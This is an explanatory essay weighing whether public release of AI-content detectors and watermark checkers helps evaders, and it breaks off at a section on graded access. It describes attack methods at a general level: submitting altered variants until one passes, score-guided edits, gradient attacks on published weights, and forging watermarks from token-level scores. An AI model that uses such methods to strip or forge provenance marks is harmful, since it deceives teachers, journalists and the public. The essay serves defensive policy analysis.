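# Does releasing AI-content detectors speed up evasion? Coevolution theory and the record

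## What content detectors do and how far one can be released

An AI-content detector judges whether a text, image, sound recording or video came from an AI system. Teachers run essays through detectors, journalists use them to check footage before publishing it, and social media platforms use them to screen uploads. Much of the early work on detection focused on deepfakes, the AI-made or AI-altered images and videos of real people that spread in the late 2010s. A second wave of work followed after ChatGPT gave the general public access to fluent machine-written text at the end of 2022.

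Whoever builds a detector has to decide who may use it. An open detector reaches both the people who need it and evaders, who alter or generate AI content so that a detector passes it as human-made or unmarked. Evaders can use the detector to check a fake before sending it out. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, and named this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. They say that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. This seems almost self-evident, but how much it matters depends on the kind of detector and how much of it the owner releases.

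### Classifiers, watermark detectors and signatures

A classifier relies on traces that generation leaves unintentionally. In video, these may be teeth that disappear between frames or facial lines that shift. In text, they are habits of phrasing. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of AI models overusing the word "quietly". Developers usually train a neural network on many genuine and AI-made examples until it can tell them apart. The network then gives each new item a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict.

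These traces are unintentional, so a classifier needs no cooperation from the company whose model made the content. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of deepfake image detectors, notes that classifiers are the only option for unmarked images. But a new generator may not leave the same traces as older ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the success of such detectors as limited, and the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by experts, judges them too immature to meet the quality requirements of EU law.

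A watermark detector tests for a hidden statistical mark that a provider deliberately builds into AI output. The test uses a key, a secret value that the generator and the detector share. In text, the key determines which word the generator picks when several would work about equally well, and a tester who has the key can check whether the words fit it. The result is a p-value, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains as a probability calculated on the assumption that the content carries no watermark, so a tiny p-value is strong evidence of a mark. The method needs text with enough choice between words, and computer code and factual sentences offer little. The EU code treats any text under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work in) as very short text and exempts it from watermarking.

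A watermark detector also tests for something narrower than a classifier does. Anthropic's key can show that Claude was probably involved in writing a passage, but not that a person wrote it or that another company's model didn't.

With provenance signatures, software attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording where the file came from. Camera makers and AI companies share a standard for this, called C2PA. Anyone can verify a signature, but that doesn't let them sign files themselves, because signing takes a private key. The key's owner therefore loses almost nothing by publishing the checker. However, the note is easily lost. A screenshot drops it, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that social media platforms routinely strip it on upload. Plain text has nowhere to carry it. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's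 checker for signed files is free to everyone, while its text-watermark detector is in a private preview for regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, along with some business customers.

### Error rates

Two numbers describe how a detector performs at a given cut-off. The detection rate is the share of AI items it flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items it flags. The chance that a particular flag is right depends on both rates and on how common AI content is among the items checked.

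If a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them from an AI model, it flags 95 of the AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 that people wrote. That means 51% of its 194 flags are wrong. If half of the essays came from an AI model, the same detector would produce 4,750 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, and a teacher could trust nearly all of them. Leibowicz and colleagues put the ratio on platforms at millions of genuine videos for every synthetic one, so a video labeled "synthetic" there would very probably be real.

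A detector's owner can make the cut-off stricter to reduce false positives. If the false positive rate in the first example fell to 0.1% and the detection rate stayed the same, only about one flag in ten would be wrong. In practice, a stricter cut-off also lowers the detection rate, and evaders don't have to change their content as much to avoid being flagged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random AI item as more AI-like than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can hide what a user most needs to know, which is how many AI items the detector catches at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector that scores 90% of AI essays above every human essay and the other 10% below every human essay has an AUROC of 0.9, and it can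 catch 90% of AI essays without flagging any human ones. A detector that scores 10% of human essays above every AI essay and the rest below every AI essay also has an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches no AI essays, because its highest-scoring essays are all human.

The choice of test material can also mislead. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine text detectors on two collections, altering the human texts in the same way as the machine texts. Earlier work had mostly altered only one of the two. Reported AUROC gains vanished, and detectors misclassified altered human text at rates of up to 100%. False accusations were concentrated on short texts. Readers can therefore learn little about whether a detector is usable from its AUROC alone or from its results on AI texts alone.

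### How much of a detector gets out

Leibowicz and colleagues rank five levels of exposure, or how much of a detector its owner opens to others. The access this gives an evader falls into four levels: no access, verdict only (yes or no), score access, and full access. Full access means having the weights (the numbers a network learned in training) or, for a text watermark, a score for every token. The exposure levels correspond only roughly to the access levels.

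| Exposure level, from most to least exposed | What the owner lets out | What an evader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | Design and weights; anyone can run it | Full access |
| Open access queries | Near-unlimited answers about submitted content | Verdict only or score access, depending on the answer |
| Public untrained model | The design without the weights | No access to the detector in use, though a well-equipped evader can train a similar one |
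| Controlled access service | Answers for approved users, often a fixed number | No access for outsiders; verdict only or score access with a stolen or misused account |
| Private use | Nothing, including the detector's existence | No access |

The mismatch arises because exposure combines how many people may query a detector with how much each answer contains. Commercial image detectors differ considerably in what they return. *VendorBench-100* found that some return category tags, others confidence scores and others a verdict in free text. Anyone with a suitable account can check a video for Google's watermark in the Gemini app. Google says the reply can show which seconds of the soundtrack carry the mark, which is more than a yes or no, although the public tool takes one file at a time.

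Large providers can no longer legally keep all their detectors secret. Since 2 August 2026, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has required any provider with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool for its own images, video and audio, with reasonable limits where the provider can demonstrate a security risk. This requirement does not cover text. The EU code does, but for now it lets signatories restrict text-watermark detection to verified experts.

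### What an evader can do at each access level

An evader with no access to the detector can only attack blindly, for example by paraphrasing an essay or recompressing a video. The evader does not know how much change is enough and may well change too much. Even if the detector is secret, its owner's actions can reveal what it detects. Leibowicz and colleagues rank immediate removal or labelling of a post as the strongest signal. A platform that labels fakes within seconds is in effect answering evaders' queries, whatever its policy on release. A delayed reaction that names no particular item is a weak signal, and statistics about a whole platform give an evader no useful information.

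With verdict-only access, an evader can keep submitting new variants until one isn't flagged. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that this takes 1,000 variants on average against a detector with 99.9% accuracy, because one in a thousand goes undetected. Against a detector that catches 95%, it would take 20. These figures assume that each variant has an independent chance of evading detection, but near-copies of one video don't, so the real numbers could be well above or below them. Limits on queries matter because they slow this process. At ten checks a day, a thousand attempts take more than three months.

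A score helps an evader more than a verdict does, because it can change before the verdict does. The evader can keep each change that lowers the score and discard the rest, making steady progress while every version is still flagged. For text watermarks, moving from a verdict to a score seems to help the evader more than moving from a score to token-level detail. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) compared attacks at different access levels in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* and concluded that a p-value for the whole text is nearly as useful as token-level scores. An evader can estimate a token's contribution by comparing the p-value with and without it.

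An evader with full access to a neural network's weights can compute a gradient instead of guessing. The gradient shows how to change every pixel at once to lower the detector's score fastest. None of this passes through the owner's servers, so the owner cannot count queries or suspend an account. The evader can also build the detector into a generator. Many image generators learn by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from fake ones, and a published detector can take that network's place. Everyone who then downloads the generator gets the evasion with it, even if they have never heard of the detector. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, whereas the owner of a hosted service can still withdraw access after a leak.

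### Evasion and forgery

Evasion makes AI content pass as human-made or unmarked. With a watermark, that means removing the mark or weakening it below the detector's cut-off. Forgery means putting a provider's watermark on content that its model did not make, for example to blame the company for a defamatory sentence. Classifiers have no mark to forge, but someone can similarly abuse them by making a genuine recording look synthetic so that others dismiss it. Human rights groups that document abuses have worried about such dismissals for years.

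Releasing a watermark detector can help forgery more than evasion. Anyone can attempt evasion without a detector, since heavy rewriting disturbs most text watermarks. But forging a watermark onto new text requires information about the key. In experiments by Milis and colleagues, forgery succeeded at most about 1% of the time when the detector returned only a yes-or-no verdict, and up to 79% of the time when it returned token-level scores. A cruder kind of forgery needs no detector, because the forger swaps a few words in text that already carries the watermark to change its meaning. A provider could therefore release a detector and see little change in evasion but a serious forgery problem, or avoid both by having the detector return less information.

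### What it would mean for evasion to speed up

The claim that release speeds up evasion could mean at least four things. One is that less time passes between the day a detector appears or changes and the day somebody first beats it. Another is that each success takes fewer queries, less money or less skilled labour. An evader who now needs 20 attempts instead of 1,000 has gained a great deal, even if the first success came long ago.

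Evasion could also come with less distortion, which is how far an attack changes the content it is meant to preserve. Distortion matters because a paraphrase that gets an essay past a detector is of little use if it ruins the essay. Milis and colleagues measure distortion on a scale where untouched text scores 0. Access to the detector's verdict modestly reduced distortion across four watermark variants, from 0.054 with blind paraphrasing to 0.046 with verdict-guided paraphrasing, and more of the guided attempts succeeded.

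The last possibility is that more people become able to evade detectors. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish evaders who can invent a new method, those who can probe a detector and assemble tools from other people's research, and those who can only use a finished app. Even if the inventors learn nothing from a release, it may still matter if it helps someone build an app for the last group.

Each of these can happen without the others, and a falling detection rate does not by itself show that any of them has happened. Shill found that the choice of generator and the length of the text affected detectors' performance more than any attack did, so a detection rate may fall after a detector's release simply because people have switched to newer models. Judging the evidence on text detectors, deepfake detectors and watermarks therefore requires all four measures and, where possible, a comparison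 with a blind attack on the same content, because release is not responsible for evasion that a blind attack already achieves.

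## The case for keeping detectors private

The argument for secrecy starts from the detection dilemma that Leibowicz and colleagues described, in which wider access to a detector makes it easier to evade. They also make the stronger claim that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in the future, particularly against evaders who can do original research. If that is right, a detector's owner should weigh the benefit of each use against the loss of future effectiveness.

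Leibowicz and colleagues supply many of the reasons for secrecy, though they do not recommend complete secrecy and conclude that no single approach is best. One reason is that people who fight fraud have often needed to keep their methods secret for a time to succeed. The paper raises this against the view, held by many computer security researchers, that a system should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Some of these researchers publish flaws on principle, even flaws that nobody can fix.

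The argument for keeping detectors private is most convincing as an argument for delay. An owner can publish a detector later but can't take back weights once they are published, so someone who doesn't know how much a release would help evaders has a reason to wait and find out.

### How evasion reaches people who could not invent it

Leibowicz and colleagues use invented characters to show how an attack can spread from its inventor to other users. Researcher Roberta, who heads an academic lab, collects every publicly shared detector and trains a new generator that defeats them all. She publishes it because she thinks breaking systems is the best way to learn to build stronger ones. Open Ophelia, a student who wants to make funny videos, adds Roberta's code to a free video editor. Propagandist Paul posts manipulated political content for profit, and Bully Bob is a teenager who fakes videos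 of his schoolmates. They couldn't have beaten a detector on their own, but now they can do it by installing the editor, even though Roberta and Ophelia never meant to help them.

This explains why someone might favour secrecy even if it does little against the most capable evaders. Nation-state Nancy, another of the characters, employs top machine-learning researchers and can steal a detector or build a similar one. Withholding a detector might not stop her, but it keeps the weights from Roberta and therefore a finished evasion tool from Paul and Bob. The benefit of secrecy depends on how much of the harm comes from people like Paul and Bob.

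The same reasoning applies to publishing attacks. In January 2021, researchers at the University of California San Diego presented a method for altering deepfakes so that detectors fail to flag them. They declined to release the code so that hostile parties could not use it, according to UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*.

Releasing one detector can also weaken a private one, even if it belongs to a different owner. An evader can find changes that fool the public detector and then try them on the private one, which often works because similar networks tend to make similar mistakes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) warns of this risk for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts into its AI-generated images. If Google released one SynthID model, attackers could use it as a stand-in for the related models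 that Google keeps internal. Publishing a detector's design without its weights carries a milder risk. An evader can train their own copy, and a fake that gets past the copy is much more likely to get past the original than an untested one.

### How many tries it takes

An evader who can submit content to a detector as often as they like doesn't need to understand how it works. Leibowicz and colleagues give an average of 1,000 variations to get past a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes, assuming each variation has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n variations succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Someone who makes 20 versions by hand has a 2% chance of success, but the chance rises to 50% after 693 tries and 63% after 1,000.

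In reality, a detector's results on variations of one video are correlated. If it recognises a face swap by the blending along the jaw, the five-hundredth copy with added background noise will fail for the same reason as the first. The table compares three imaginary detectors that each catch 99.9% of fakes overall but differ in which fakes they miss. In each case, the evader keeps submitting variations of a single fake.

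| Which fakes get through | Success within 20 tries | Success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every variation of every fake has a 0.1% chance | 2% | 63% |
| 1% of fakes are borderline, and each variation of those has a 10% chance; the rest never get through | 0.9% | 1% |
| One fake in 1,000 always gets through; the rest never do | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the second detector, 99% of evaders never succeed however many times they try, so an average number of tries doesn't apply to them. As long as the overall miss rate stays at one in a thousand, this kind of correlation can only lower the evader's chances. The figure of 1,000 therefore overstates the danger from someone who makes random changes to one video.

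Evaders have ways around this, though. An evader who doesn't mind which fake gets through can submit 1,000 different fakes instead of 1,000 copies of one, which restores the original odds. An evader can also replace random changes with edits that hide the traces a detector relies on. The 99.9% figure applies to ordinary fakes, and fakes edited this way may get through far more often. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 20 would get through 64% of the time.

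A detector's failures can also be correlated across videos, so an edit that gets one video past it may well work on the next. If an evader uses 1,000 queries to find such an edit and then applies it to 500 videos, the search averages two queries per video. A limit on queries slows the search but doesn't stop anyone from reusing the edit. This seems to me the best argument for allowing no queries at all.

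Attackers need even less luck when a detector returns a score. The San Diego team altered the face in every frame of a deepfake. Attackers who could only query the detector for the probability that a frame was fake succeeded with 86% of uncompressed videos and 78% of compressed ones. Those with full access succeeded with more than 99% of uncompressed videos and 85% of compressed ones. Hiding the weights but still giving out scores protected the detectors only slightly on compressed video, which is mostly what people share online. Both kinds of attacker had some access, so the experiment does not show how well an attacker with none would have done.

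### What enforcement gives away

A platform that labels fakes quickly lets evaders test their fakes against its detector, even if the detector has no public interface. In one of Leibowicz and colleagues' scenarios, contractors working for a character named Nancy post a fake, see an automatic label appear, and then post slightly altered copies until one stays unlabelled.

A platform can give evaders less information by delaying its response to a fake, but journalists and prosecutors can reveal just as much as the platform does. When a journalist calls out a fake video or a prosecutor uses it as evidence, its maker learns that someone can detect it. Explaining how they detected it tells the maker more, but without an explanation the public may not believe that the video is fake.

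Delaying action on detected content to protect a detector also lets some attacks succeed. A bully doesn't care if the platform eventually removes his video, as long as it stays up for a few hours. A market manipulator may need to fool trading algorithms for only a fraction of a second. If the platform waits a day, both succeed. Delay makes more sense against a propaganda network that needs its accounts to survive for months.

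Leibowicz and colleagues also imagine Twitter privately running 15 detectors just to estimate how much synthetic media its users upload. The estimate can inform policy without helping evaders, but it doesn't protect anyone from a particular fake.

### Who has held detectors back

In 2018 the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu had a tool that spotted deepfakes by their unnatural blinking. He acknowledged that a skilled forger could beat it by collecting images of the person blinking. His team had a more effective technique, but he was keeping it secret. "We have a little advantage over the forgers right now," he said in an interview reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *US Dept of Defense Created Tool To Catch Deep Fakes* (2018). He wanted to hold off on revealing it "at least for a little bit", so he was arguing for a delay rather than permanent secrecy.

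Facebook combined secrecy with openness. In 2020 it ran a contest for deepfake detectors and required the winner, Selim Seferbekov, to publish his algorithm. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said that its engineers would probably borrow ideas from the winning code. He said they would not deploy the same software, partly so that people couldn't work out how to trick it (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*). The Verge reported that Facebook would keep its own detector secret to prevent reverse-engineering. However, the more its engineers borrowed from the public code, the more useful that code would be to evaders as a stand-in for the secret detector. Facebook has written that no company can solve the problem alone.

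Google first released SynthID to a limited number of cloud customers, as Gowal and Kohli announced in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (2023). By October 2025, when Gowal, Bunel and colleagues described the system in detail, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and trusted testers could use the verification service. Their paper gives the clearest recent account of what an owner gains by limiting access, though it does not argue that detection must stay secret. Making a watermark withstand many kinds of attack either reduces its performance or makes it more visible. Because outsiders did not have the weights, the team could concentrate on making query-based attacks impractical at scale. They considered this more achievable than stopping a determined attacker with full access, although they also tested SynthID against stronger attacks than they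 expected to face.

Gowal and colleagues also point out that Google can update the detector at any time but can't change the marks on images already in circulation. Any weakness an attacker finds in how the system embeds the mark therefore remains in every image that carries it. They conclude that purely internal use leaves attackers the fewest openings, because the company can control who sees the models, the keys, and pairs of marked and unmarked images.

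Some academic designs assume that only the owner can run the detector. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), which presents a watermarking method for images, is one example. Its evidence about security rests on that assumption, so an owner who made the detector public would need new tests.

Companies may also withhold detectors for reasons unrelated to evasion, and such decisions are not evidence for the detection dilemma. OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT text and a working detector for about a year without releasing either, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Staff disagreed about whether to release them, and one worry was losing business, because some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text.

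Several companies have since opened their detectors to the public. The European Broadcasting Union (2026) describes how Google extended SynthID checks from journalists and early testers to anyone using Gemini, Chrome or Search. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company previewed a public checker for its own images in May 2026, then added audio and access for developers' software in July. When the checker finds no mark, it does not rule out that the image came from OpenAI's tools. This protects ordinary users from false reassurance, but someone trying to strip the mark still learns that the checker no longer finds it.

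These public tools look for marks that the companies added themselves. Nvidia's new video detector looks for statistical traces that many generators leave. Nvidia intends it for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and EBU reports that the public can try a demo but will not get the full product. Nvidia may also have commercial reasons for restricting access.

### Content the detector has never seen

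The main objection to secrecy is that private detectors fail even when nobody is trying to beat them. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities recognise deepfakes, lists several causes of failure in automated detectors: unfamiliar manipulation methods, later processing of the file, changes in the kind of content, and deliberate adaptation by evaders. Secrecy helps only with the last. In Facebook's contest, the leading entries lost much of their accuracy on videos from real users, though nobody had made those videos to fool detectors.

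Leibowicz and colleagues' Twitter scenario has the same problem. Roberta publishes a generator that inserts people into crowds without swapping their faces, and all 15 secret detectors miss the resulting videos. Twitter adds a sixteenth detector, which catches two in three. That is too unreliable for automatic labels but good enough to estimate how many of these videos users have uploaded. If the detector correctly flags 200, the total is probably about 300.

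Supporters of secrecy can reply that new generators make both public and private detectors less effective, but only public detectors also have people actively working to defeat them. An evader who doesn't know about a detector has no reason to abandon the methods it catches. In another of the scenarios, Propagandist Paul can't understand why *The New York Times* is so good at exposing his fakes, because he doesn't know that its reporters have access to a restricted detector.

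The strength of this reply depends on how much informed attacks outperform blind ones. For text watermarks, the difference can be small. Milis and colleagues found that access to a verdict only modestly reduced the distortion from paraphrasing, so an owner who hides the verdict may not gain much. Hiding the scores that deepfake classifiers return would probably help more, given the San Diego results, but measuring how much would require a blind attack on the same videos.

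Secrecy can also make content from new generators harder to detect, because an owner who shares nothing has to find each generator and collect examples of its output without outside help. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that if owners share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances, while generators keep improving.

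## The case for releasing detectors openly

People who favour open release first point out that evaders don't need access to a detector. A student can paraphrase an essay, which often removes the watermark. According to Milis and colleagues, watermarking researchers assumed that a public detector would make tampering easy, and companies kept their detectors private for that reason, but nobody had measured how much access helps an attacker. After measuring this for text, the team questioned "the need to keep detectors fully private".

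Most of the arguments for openness need only a public web page that returns verdicts, not weights that anyone can download.

### What secrecy protects

If blind attacks, made without access to the detector, already work, secrecy prevents only the extra evasions that access would allow. Suppose blind paraphrasing gets 80 of 100 AI essays past a private detector, and students who can check their paraphrases against it get 90 through. The owner should then weigh the ten extra missed essays, not all 90, against the benefits of release. Milis and colleagues measured a similar gap for paraphrased text, where access to a yes-or-no verdict added 4 to 11 percentage points to blind removal rates of 70% to 95%.

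Tools that strip watermarks from text are also already available. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the legal scholar Edwards (2026) expects most people to ignore these tools, so watermarks will probably keep working in everyday use. If she is right, a finished evasion tool does less harm than the story of Roberta, Paul and Bob suggests.

However, the ten-essay figure doesn't account for whether students know they will be caught. When 100 students paraphrase blindly, the detector catches 20, and nobody can tell beforehand which 20. With a public detector, the ten whose paraphrases still fail find out at home and can write the essay themselves. If they do, and the teacher uses the same detector, it catches nobody. A school that relies on students' fear of detection therefore loses more from a public detector than the gap in success rates suggests.

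The argument also fails for forgery, which rarely works without access to a detector. Milis and colleagues themselves rule out releasing a detector that shows token-level scores.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers who distrust secrecy usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. His third requirement was that users can change the key whenever they like.

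These two requirements belong together. Many people handle a cipher's design, so somebody will eventually leak it, and replacing it may take years. A key can be replaced in moments, so a sensible designer relies only on the key being secret. The principle is that designers should assume the enemy has the design, not that publishing a design makes it safer. Publication lets other people check whether the system is secure under that assumption.

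With a keyed watermark, an evader who knows exactly how the key steers the choice of words still can't calculate a text's score without the key. If the key leaks, the provider can mark new text with another one, and whatever evaders learned about the old key is useless against the new text. Text already in circulation keeps its old mark, though. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a replacement detector must still recognise content that the provider marked earlier, so the provider has to keep testing for a key that forgers may now hold.

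Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing the design of a text-watermark detector while keeping its key secret. The detector itself contains the key, so releasing a version that people can run on their own computers gives the key away. The principle doesn't settle whether the owner should answer queries, and detailed answers can reveal a good deal about the key.

A text watermark with separate keys for marking and checking, like a provenance signature, would avoid the problem, but no design so far is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Milis and colleagues report that existing attempts either work only if editing leaves a stretch of the text intact or are impractical to build for predictable text.

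Milis and colleagues propose a substitute that splits the watermark between two keys. The generator picks one of the keys at random for each token. The provider publishes one key, so that anyone can test for that half of the watermark, and keeps the other secret. In untouched text the two halves score about equally, but someone who edits the text using the public half's token-level scores mostly changes that half's score. The provider can check both halves and treats a large gap between their scores as evidence of tampering. Careful attackers can keep the gap small, and some of their forgeries get through. Milis and colleagues trace the idea to a 1997 scheme for video watermarks, and they don't claim that theirs is unforgeable.

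A classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its owner can keep the weights secret while publishing the design, but the weights don't meet Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that a key be easy to change. Changing them means retraining the network, and the new version will probably share many of the old one's mistakes, so much of what an evader learned about the old version will still be useful. A published classifier has to withstand someone who knows everything about it, and the deepfake detectors in the San Diego experiments could not.

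### What outsiders can find and fix

A detector can perform much worse elsewhere than in its developers' own tests. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) built a collection of AI texts by giving language models examples of human writing to imitate and by further training 18 small models on particular kinds of text. Many existing detectors struggled with these texts, even though some detectors do very well on standard collections.

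Thorat and Caines also trained their own classifiers using two methods. The standard method did slightly better on their test set, so a school relying on that test would have chosen it. But when they simulated a school's use of the classifiers with student essays from other collections, the standard classifier's lowest false positive rate was 91%, compared with 0.7% for the other. The two detected similar shares of the AI essays, 86% and 84%.

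Finding a failure like this requires many queries and texts that the developer didn't choose, but not the weights. Thorat and Caines advise any organisation that releases a classifier to keep looking for its weaknesses "before attackers exploit" them. Their example is Pangram Labs, which collects texts its detector gets wrong and retrains it on them. Pangram's detector did considerably better than the other existing detectors on Thorat and Caines's collection of texts. This is good evidence for constant testing but weaker evidence for open weights, because a company can retrain its detector in-house. Open weights matter more when the owner has lost interest in the detector, or when outsiders want to adapt it to a language or type of writing that the owner neglects.

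Combining detectors also requires access to each one. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. But their mistakes may well be related, and the only way to find out is to run both on the same texts. Combined detectors can also still make many mistakes. Thorat and Caines describe a 2020 experiment on fake reviews that merged the scores of three detectors, including OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. At the cut-off where false positives and false negatives were equally common, the combination still got 22.5% of texts wrong.

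Anyone who wants to check an unattributed text for watermarks has to ask every provider separately, and Milis and colleagues note that most providers keep their text detectors secret. If a provider published even part of its detector, platforms could build it into their own checks. They would have to set the cut-offs carefully, because twenty detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of human texts would together flag about 2%.

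California's legislature heard a similar argument about images, sound and video. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the state's transparency law, warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" in his statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). California requires large platforms to read provenance data only if the data follow widely adopted standards, so a platform could ignore a provider's own mark without its users ever learning of it. Becker also conceded that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attack. Shared standards make checking easier, but an evader who defeats a widely shared mark can use the same method on many providers' content.

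### People whom a detector accuses

A false positive can make a student lose a grade or a writer lose a contract. To contest it, they need to know which detector was used, where the cut-off was, and how often the detector wrongly flags writing like theirs, which may differ from the advertised error rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays overall, and a student runs 20 essays through it that she wrote under supervision. If it flags four, the 1% figure is almost certainly wrong for her, because at that rate four or more flags would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 such tests. The flag on her latest essay is then much weaker evidence than her teacher thought. She can run this test only if she has access to the detector, though the same 20 queries would also help an evader.

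Even a correct watermark detection can mislead. Some fiction writers feared for their reputations when Anthropic began marking Claude's text, because the mark can appear on work that Claude only helped with. Edwards stresses that a watermark "does not prove who wrote the text". She expects lawyers to argue from both the presence and the absence of marks, often before judges who have neither the training nor the budget for forensics. If courts are going to hear such evidence, both sides need to be able to run the test, though Edwards herself doesn't call for open detectors.

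The EU code gives an accused person some help. Signatories must supply a digitally signed copy of a result on request, with a timestamp and a hash (a short code calculated from the content), so both sides can confirm they are discussing the same text. They must also disclose, where feasible, whether the result is based on a watermark, metadata or forensic analysis. But when a signatory restricts text-watermark detection to verified experts, the code's examples of such experts include educational organisations but not students. A university could therefore check an essay with a tool that the essay's author can't use. This is most likely to happen with text, the type of content for which the code's drafters trust detection least.

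### Who gets access when access is limited

Leibowicz and colleagues worry that restrictions protect detectors in wealthier countries and leave people in poorer ones with little access. Vetting applicants takes organisations with money and staff. A reporter at a large American newspaper can probably find one, but a local fact-checker in a country without one may have nobody to ask, even if fakes do more damage there. The restrictions also might not stop a well-funded evader such as a nation-state.

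They also acknowledge that unrestricted access could leave everyone, including fact-checkers, with equally useless detectors. They nevertheless conclude that "it behooves us to aim for equity in detection capacity", and they want funding for training as well as tools. A newsroom without an engineer can do little with free model weights and would get more use from a free web page. But some groups can't safely upload their material, such as a human rights group holding a witness's video. They need software that runs on their own computers, which is also the form that helps evaders most.

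### What the law requires

In 2021, Leibowicz and colleagues thought governments would probably fail to dictate how widely developers share their detectors, because earlier attempts to restrict encryption software had failed. Governments have since moved towards requiring access to detectors, at least to those for marks that AI providers add themselves.

The EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated content detectable since 2 August 2026. The European Commission notes an exception for systems already on the market by then. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary transparency code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

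California's requirement was due to begin on 1 January 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 2 August (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). At first it applied only to providers that met a threshold of a million monthly users. About eight weeks later, on 30 September, the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and extended the requirement to any provider whose generative system is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

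India's rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026. Mondaq reports that large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, verify the answers by technical means and label synthetic content. Text-only content is exempt.

| Rules | Must the public have a tool? | Must it be free? | What limits are allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (signatories only) | Yes, where the public may encounter the content | Yes, but signatories with under a million monthly users may charge for heavy use of a costly tool | Access can be narrower for closed settings; text-watermark and forensic detection can be for verified experts only |
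| *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended | Yes, for images, video and audio | Yes | Reasonable limits against demonstrable security risks or malicious use |
| India's rules, as described by Mondaq | No such duty described | No such duty described | Platforms do the checking themselves |

Neither the EU code nor California's law requires a provider to publish weights or a secret key, and a hosted checker is enough under both. Edwards describes California's law as covering text watermarks, but the wording of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, still excludes text. The tool must accept uploads or links and take requests from other software. A provider may also send users to a compliant third-party tool, so providers could share a checker.

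SB 1000 widened the duty but also loosened it. Providers may now limit access "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes", as well as for demonstrable security risks. Submitting altered copies of a fake until one passes would probably count as misuse, but the law doesn't define "misuse".

The EU code encourages signatories to use rate limits against attacks. But it also guarantees unlimited free checks to journalists, researchers, schools and several other groups, so theirs are the accounts an evader would most want to steal.

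### The reply from fraud prevention

Fraud investigators have good reason to doubt that openness makes a system stronger. Suppose a bank holds every transfer above $1,000 for inspection. The rule works until criminals learn the figure and start sending $990. The bank knows the rule won't last, but it stops a lot of fraud in the meantime. That interval is the "period of obscurity" that Leibowicz and colleagues mention. A classifier resembles the bank's rule because it depends on habits that evaders would drop if they knew about them. This objection to openness is therefore most convincing for classifiers, which fit Kerckhoffs's principle worst because they have no key to change once the method is known.

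Supporters of openness can answer that a bank finds out when a fraud rule stops working because customers complain about missing money, whereas nobody complains about an AI essay that got a good mark. The owner of a secret detector may therefore keep trusting it long after evaders have found a way around it, and outside testing is one of the few ways to discover the failure. A bank can also clear up a false alarm by phoning the customer. A university can't settle a cheating accusation that way, so it has less excuse for relying on a test the accused can't examine, though secrecy is easier to defend when a flag only starts an investigation.

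Thorat and Caines compare text detection with the hunt for automated accounts on social media, where researchers have kept competing with bot makers since 2010. They expect any detector to become less effective eventually and want its owner to keep improving it. On that view, an owner doesn't need to keep a detector secret if they can update it faster than evaders adapt. Changing a watermark key can be fast enough for new text, but retraining a classifier may not be, particularly if evaders can test each new version on the day it comes out.

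## The case for graded access

Graded access is a compromise between secrecy and open release. The owner gives the strongest detector to people they trust and a weaker one to everyone else. Leibowicz and colleagues call the aim "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing enough to keep detection research going but not so much that anyone can train a generator against the best detector.

### Who gets which detector

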